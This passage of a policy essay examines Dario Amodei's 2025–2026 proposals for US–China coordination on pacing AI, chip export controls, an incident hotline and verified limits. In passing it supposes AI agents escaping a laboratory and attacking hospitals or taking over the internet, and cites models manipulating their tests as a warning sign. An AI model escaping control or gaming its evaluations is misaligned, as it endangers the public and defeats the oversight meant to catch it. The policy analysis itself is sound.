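Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A similar ban for AI could still help, since much of the danger comes from terrorists and other individuals whom both governments want to stop. But it would not meet Amodei's demand for verification if he extended that demand beyond the speed of AI development to include weapons.

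### November and December: coordination with controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei summarises the third step as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His short summary in September did not name China or mention the controls, although he discussed both later in that essay. "Coordination on AI safety" is vague and could describe anything from regular incident reports to a cap on training.

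Most of the November essay concerns American legislation. Amodei proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. An American law could impose these on Anthropic and its domestic competitors but not on labs in China. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and says authoritarian states must not build it first.

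Amodei's position on a pause looked slightly different a few weeks later. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. Support on these terms requires little of Anthropic at present, because nobody knows how to verify such a freeze. His support would matter more if researchers solved that problem, since he would then have a public commitment to live up to.

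When the September essay appeared, Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether Amodei had changed his doctrine. In January, Amodei saw no way to slow down with China, but by September he wanted governments to look for one. He still thought democracies should stay ahead in the meantime.

| Date | Statement | What it would involve for China | Main condition | Kind of cooperation |
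|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | ChinaTalk interview | Talks and modest shared goals | Strong evidence of danger before anything larger | Dialogue, perhaps some common standards |
| February 2025 | Anthropic on the Paris summit | Talks on security risks, with safety rules at home | Democracies lead | Dialogue |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Restraint on biological weapons | No general halt without enforcement | A narrow common standard |
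| June 2026 | Anthropic's report, quoted by Goldstein | Stopping or slowing with others, though the report does not name China | Each developer can verify the rest | Verified limits, as an option |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Joining work on the necessary tools | None | Preparation for verified limits |
| September 2026 | Amodei, first pacing essay | Slowing down alongside democracies | Verification; until then, no American slowdown beyond the lead | Verified limits |
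| September 2026 | CBS interview, quoted by Shultz | A treaty on AI and biological weapons | None reported | A narrow common standard |
| November 2026 | Amodei, second pacing essay | Coordination on AI safety | Export controls stay | Not specified |
| December 2026 | Remarks reported by Betz | A freeze on frontier development | Global and verifiable | Verified limits |

### What governments have done

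President Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit in September 2026, less than a month after dismissing the idea of slowing down AI. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauds both efforts in a footnote to his November essay.

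He also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in support of the first step of his plan, which concerns oversight of companies. He says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, and he does not present it as an agreement with China.

The hotline belongs under incident reporting and doesn't oblige either country to slow down, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. American officials could use the hotline to quickly explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agents.

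But a hotline helps only if both governments use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials may be just as reluctant to report an accident that embarrasses a leading company or reveals what its unreleased models can do. If they do report accidents honestly, each government will learn about failures in the other country's models, which would give both some of the shared evidence that Amodei said in 2025 they would need before agreeing to anything larger.

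## Whether restricting China and cooperating with it can go together

Amodei wants the United States to seek a joint slowdown in AI development with China while withholding chips from it. A slowdown takes more goodwill than a hotline, which two governments can use even while each tries to hold the other back. Anthropic's main argument that the two policies are compatible is in *2028*, its May 2026 paper. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and writes that the prospects for productive engagement "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

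Anthropic made this claim about talks, four months before Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. If it also holds for a slowdown, restricting China now will make an agreement easier to reach later, but if it doesn't, every measure that widens the lead may make an agreement harder to reach.

Anthropic wants America to win in AI and wants restraint elsewhere for the same reason. Clark (2025) told a House committee that America had to prevail in AI, but that winning was "Necessary but not Sufficient". He called AI a proliferation problem as much as a contest between great powers, partly because people can misuse it. Even a country that wins has to worry about dangerous models built elsewhere.

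### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic describes two hypothetical worlds and argues that Washington's choices in 2026 will largely decide between them.

| | America has a large lead | China is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's choices | Closes loopholes in chip controls and disrupts distillation | Leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls |
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
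| World market | Chinese companies compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses | Chinese state hackers get into more critical infrastructure |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In the scenario where the United States has a large lead, China does not match the best American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. More countries want to join the American side, which enlarges the market for American AI and strengthens the lead. The United States gains "significant leverage" to get China to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the other scenario, Chinese models are slightly weaker than American ones, but China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces.

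These scenarios combine outcomes that might not occur together. Washington might close every loophole and Chinese models might still be only five months behind, because Chinese developers had learned the methods anyway. Or America might get its 18-month lead and Beijing might refuse to talk. Anthropic's paper describes the leverage but no negotiation, so it doesn't explain why Beijing would make concessions.

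The claim that a lead helps cooperation depends on three premises:

- A lead gives the country in front time to be careful.
- A lead gives it bargaining power.
- A close race makes both sides cut corners.

Anthropic is not alone in holding both positions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending America's lead over China, both to gain time for managing risks and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. It also recommends faster work on verification, so that governments that distrust each other have a way to make a deal.

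### A lead as a store of time

Suppose a country is 18 months ahead and slows down while its rival carries on at full speed. It wants to stay at least two months in front, in case it has misjudged the gap. If its speed is a fraction of normal, then:

months of slowdown = (lead − 2) ÷ (1 − speed)

At half speed, the country loses half a month of its lead every month, so it can stay at that pace for 32 months. A country that started three months ahead could do so for only two months.

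| Speed | With an 18-month lead | With a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 64 months | 4 months |
| Half of normal | 32 months | 2 months |
| Complete stop | 16 months | 1 month |

The country gains the same total extra time at every speed, 16 months with the long lead and one month with the short one. America's present lead is three to seven months on most measures, which is much closer to the short one.

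Slowing AI development could use up a short lead over China. In his November essay, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives projections from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If China kept its normal pace, a three-month lead would be longer than the first delay but shorter than the second. An 18-month lead would exceed both by more than a year. The projections are medians with wide uncertainty, and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

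The premise about time is therefore sound, but people disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and an 18-month lead would provide most of that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. In his view, even the lead in Anthropic's good scenario would only give the two governments more time to negotiate.

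Using a lead for safety also conflicts with using it for bargaining. A country with an 18-month lead that spends 16 months of it on safety work has only two months left when it negotiates. In Anthropic's good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so America can't have spent much of it. The conflict is less severe if the bargaining power comes from chips, since America could slow its AI development and still control the chip supply.

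### Bargaining power and its limits

A lead in AI could help Washington bargain in two ways. China might prefer mutual limits to a race in which it expected to fall further behind. Washington could also offer something China couldn't get elsewhere, such as access to American models or chips.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this idea mixed support. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union would not accept a plan that left America with a monopoly in the meantime, and tested its own bomb three years later. The first agreement to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when they were roughly level. But in 1963, when America had several times as many warheads, they had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. America's large lead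 did not prevent agreement on a narrow subject that worried both governments, but it did not make the Soviet Union accept being permanently behind.

Bauschard asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A frightened government might make concessions. It might also put more money into its own chips, steal models, or threaten the data centres, another example of the security dilemma. In its good scenario, Anthropic calls America's advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression" but doesn't say what Beijing might do while America was still building it.

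### Whether a close race makes both sides careless

Anthropic argues that when the gap between American and Chinese AI is small, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This makes sense on its face. Suppose proper testing takes three months. If the gap is 18 months, skipping the tests doesn't change which country is ahead. But if the gap is three months, the country behind can catch up by skipping them, and the leading country may lose its lead if it tests properly.

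The evidence is less clear. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than American frontier models did. But Moonshot was already behind, so its record could equally mean that companies that are behind are less careful whatever the gap, because they have fewer safety staff and are in a hurry to catch up. A longer American lead would not help with that, or with the rivalry among American companies, which only American law could restrain.

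The events of autumn 2026 count somewhat against the premise. The American lead was a few months, much as in Anthropic's bad scenario, yet the heads of the main American laboratories endorsed a slowdown and the White House moved to set up a hotline with Beijing. Frightening incidents seem to have encouraged cooperation more than the size of the lead did. This doesn't refute Anthropic, which claims only that a large lead offers the best prospects for cooperation, but talks evidently don't require one.

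### Why China would sign a deal that kept it second

Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange in a Beijing conference room. The writer remarked that the Americans and Soviets had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his counterpart replied. If China's leaders believe that the Soviets negotiated with Washington and lost anyway, they will suspect a similar trap in any proposal from an American who wants to stay ahead, even though arms control was hardly the main cause of the Soviet collapse.

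*How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, starts from this reluctance. It argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Throttling here presumably means restricting the chips and other trade that Chinese AI depends on. The subtitle suggests an exchange in which America refrains from throttling China if China agrees to pace itself. Amodei wants many of the same restrictions, but he wants them in order to protect the lead and thinks they should stay in place during any coordination.

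Countries have sometimes agreed to remain weaker than their rivals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. It couldn't afford to outbuild America, and in return both Western powers promised not to add fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. This made Japan secure in its own waters despite its smaller fleet. Many of its naval officers still hated the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China might accept a similar bargain if it expected to do worse by racing and got something it valued in return, but Japan's withdrawal suggests that the bargain would last only as long as China thought it worthwhile.

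Much also depends on what the deal limits. If an equal speed limit halves both countries' pace, the gap between them never closes. A ceiling stops both at the same level of ability until safety work catches up. If America is 18 months ahead and reaches the ceiling in January 2028, China draws level in July 2029. China therefore has an obvious reason to prefer a ceiling, while America has an obvious reason to prefer a speed limit.

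The ceiling is difficult for Amodei because it would let China catch up during the years when he wants America to pull further ahead. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he wrote in September that his proposed restrictions would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". If he insists on that wider lead, he rules out the kind of deal that Beijing is most likely to find fair.

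### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes something close to a temporary ceiling. Wagman formerly headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in that field. She doesn't expect the two governments to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. She would begin with the risk that an AI system escapes control or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe, because both countries would lose if either happened.

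She advises the governments to negotiate when AI development should slow down, rather than how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was arriving faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before their models gained that ability.

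Neither side would have to believe the other's promises. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. In rough terms, a government has reason to comply when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If cheating is worth $100 billion and inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion to deter it. If they would catch only a tenth, the penalty has to exceed $1 trillion.

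The Financial Action Task Force, whose members include the United States and China, shows that pressure of this kind can work among countries that distrust one another. It can't fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then become more suspicious of business from those countries. AI is a harder case because the gain from cheating could be enormous. If a government thought, as Amodei does, that powerful AI would decide the balance of world power, it might risk almost any penalty. Better detection would therefore matter more than heavier penalties, but a secret training run may be hard to detect because it may need only tens of thousands of chips.

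Wagman's plan would also place a heavier burden on whoever is ahead. American developers would probably see most of the warning signs first, and would have to slow down while Chinese developers were still approaching the same point. That might appeal to Beijing, but American officials would be hard to persuade unless they were convinced that the danger was real and that China would slow down when its turn came.

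### What Beijing objected to

China's official response to the September essay was hostile but did not rule out an agreement. The foreign ministry complained about fearmongering but also said that all parties should work together on AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* went further in an editorial, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

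At the same time, Beijing was asking for international AI rules of its own. ABC News notes that Xi Jinping has called for a framework for governing AI among Global South countries, and that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants to speed up work on a system for preventing AI security risks. Chinese officials may count political dissent among those risks. Still, these public statements leave China room to negotiate, probably in forums where it has more influence than Washington.

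Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, accused Amodei of inconsistency. He told Global Times that Amodei admits a global slowdown needs China's cooperation but also calls for restrictions meant to slow China and widen America's lead.

A country can, in principle, restrict a rival's access to technology and still cooperate with it. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies jointly controlled exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and Washington signed its main arms treaties with Moscow while those controls were in force. But Xiang points out that China would be agreeing to slow down after an American embargo had already slowed it down. Unless the embargo eased, China would give up more of its progress and get only America's promise to slow down as well.

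Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the United States and China each want to make sure the other can't establish a "tech chokepoint" over them. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Restricting China and cooperating with it can go together on narrow subjects. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on AI and nuclear weapons. Xi accepted it two years after American chip controls began, and Washington tightened the controls again about two weeks later. A hotline or a ban on using AI to make biological weapons could also exist alongside the controls, because neither depends on how many chips China has.

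Verified limits are different because inspectors would have to count chips. An accurate count in China would include smuggled chips and could reveal who had supplied them. Washington could use that information to shut the smuggling routes, so Chinese laboratories would be helping to enforce the embargo against themselves. Beijing would probably demand an amnesty for declared chips before admitting inspectors, which would conflict with Anthropic's call for stricter enforcement.

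### Whether hostile language defeats its purpose

Other critics think Amodei's tone makes cooperation less likely. Shultz accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and cites his remark to CBS that he has "a hawkish position on China". In an Effective Altruism Forum comment about chip controls, alesziegler argues more broadly that hostile steps, especially in AI, damage the trust that a joint pause would need. The commenter thinks the controls make sense only if one is very confident that superintelligence built in America would go well, and less confident about superintelligence built in China.

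That condition is too strict, because someone who feared superintelligence from either country could still support the controls if they slowed the race as a whole. The point about trust is stronger, though it matters less for an agreement like Wagman's, which is meant to work without trust.

Amodei also had to persuade readers in Washington, and language that reassures American officials may alarm Chinese ones. President Trump dismissed the essay even though it included chip controls, and a slowdown plan without them would have been easier to reject.

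Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Communist Party seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. A pause would be more convincing than an essay because the United States would be giving something up. But it would also quickly use up a short lead, so the plan depends on Washington recognising in time that talks had failed.

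### The charge that slowing down is a gift to China

Hawks object to the cooperative part of Amodei's position. They call a slowdown a gift to China, as in Leavy's September headline, because they expect American companies to obey the limits and Chinese ones to ignore them.

According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answers in the November version are that America has other ways to restrain China, has to weigh competition with China against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asked Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

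Others think a slowdown would set America back less than hawks fear. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and that this advantage is growing. *America First* goes furthest and asks whether America could slow down alone, since it would need China's agreement only if China might otherwise overtake it.

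Hawks who accept the American agencies' account of distillation should find the AI Futures Project's argument hard to reject. The argument about compute is weaker, because a large advantage in chips has so far produced only a short lead in models. The case for pacing alone would need a much longer lead than the current one, or better evidence that China couldn't reach the frontier by itself.

### Commercial self-interest

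In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning. Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters running, was beating OpenAI, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. It was also telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think the industry should be left to regulate itself.

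Chinese critics concentrate on the restrictions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that cheap, fast-improving Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wants to protect the company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that if people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and its influence on policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar case against American technology executives more broadly. It cites a full-page advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

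Anthropic stands to gain in several ways:

- Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones. With weaker competition from them, Anthropic could charge more and sell in more countries. In its good scenario for 2028, Chinese companies have lost almost all of the world market.
- Anthropic needs huge numbers of chips, and chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may be easier for American companies to buy.
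- A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the leading company in front. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

But Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, to follow its mission. It gave up sales to Chinese-controlled companies and refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. It has let outside evaluators in. In November it committed to an experimental 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the longest stage of building a new model.

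Refusing Chinese customers cost Anthropic money but also made it harder for future competitors to learn from Claude, so it is weak evidence of selflessness. The quarrel with the Pentagon is better evidence, because it made Anthropic a powerful enemy and had no clear commercial benefit. The November steps are fairly small. Lifland calculates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting period would push back full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress. Mowshowitz, who often praises Anthropic, concludes that it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts the company.

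None of this shows that Amodei is wrong about China, and his claims deserve examination even though he has a motive to make them. His interest is a good reason to discount claims that only Anthropic can check, such as its totals for distillation, but a weaker reason to dismiss his arguments about leads and races, which anyone can examine. A much better test of his motives would be whether he supported a deal that made the world safer but let Chinese competitors catch up, though no government has yet presented him with one.

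### Trading chip controls for verified limits

Chip controls could be part of such a deal. China would accept monitoring of its large data centres and a cap on training, and the United States would license chips for the monitored sites and stop shipments if the monitoring stopped. Each side would have something to lose, so the deal would answer Lee's question more fully than a hotline does.

Anthropic does not appear to have proposed easing chip controls in exchange for an agreement with China. Its May paper says that getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states requires a lead, and lists trade among the subjects on which Washington would have leverage, but it recommends only tighter controls. In November Amodei still wanted to keep the controls in place. He could reply that it makes no sense to announce concessions before negotiations begin. But if the controls are never negotiable,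 they can weaken China without giving it any reason to sign an agreement.

Such a trade would be risky because chips keep working after delivery. Suppose the two governments agreed on 500,000 advanced chips in five instalments of 100,000, each after a successful inspection. If China expelled the inspectors after the first delivery, it would keep 100,000 chips, perhaps enough for a training run as large as Anthropic's biggest. Renting China computing power abroad would be safer, since the owner could cut it off, but China would be accepting the sort of chokepoint Lee describes.

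It is also uncertain how much Beijing would concede in return for looser chip controls. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticizes the Trump administration's chip deal that year for giving China access to chips and getting little in return, and says China didn't even want them. Yet Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* reports that Beijing was pressing Washington to lift its controls on advanced memory. Both can be true, because finished American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, while memory would help Huawei make more of its own chips. The concessions China values most are therefore the ones that would do most to end America's advantage permanently, so Washington would have to demand a great deal in return.

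Washington has so far traded access to chips for money. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the administration as auctioning that access to the highest bidder without a coherent strategy for competing with China. The 25 per cent fee on each H200 raises revenue for the Treasury but does not get inspectors into Chinese data centres.

The bills that Amodei supports would change this. The AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month ban would keep a president from giving away Blackwell-class chips for little in return, but also from offering them quickly in exchange for verified limits. The president might have to ask Congress to change the law first. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year of his September essay, that could happen while the ban still prevents negotiators from making such an offer.
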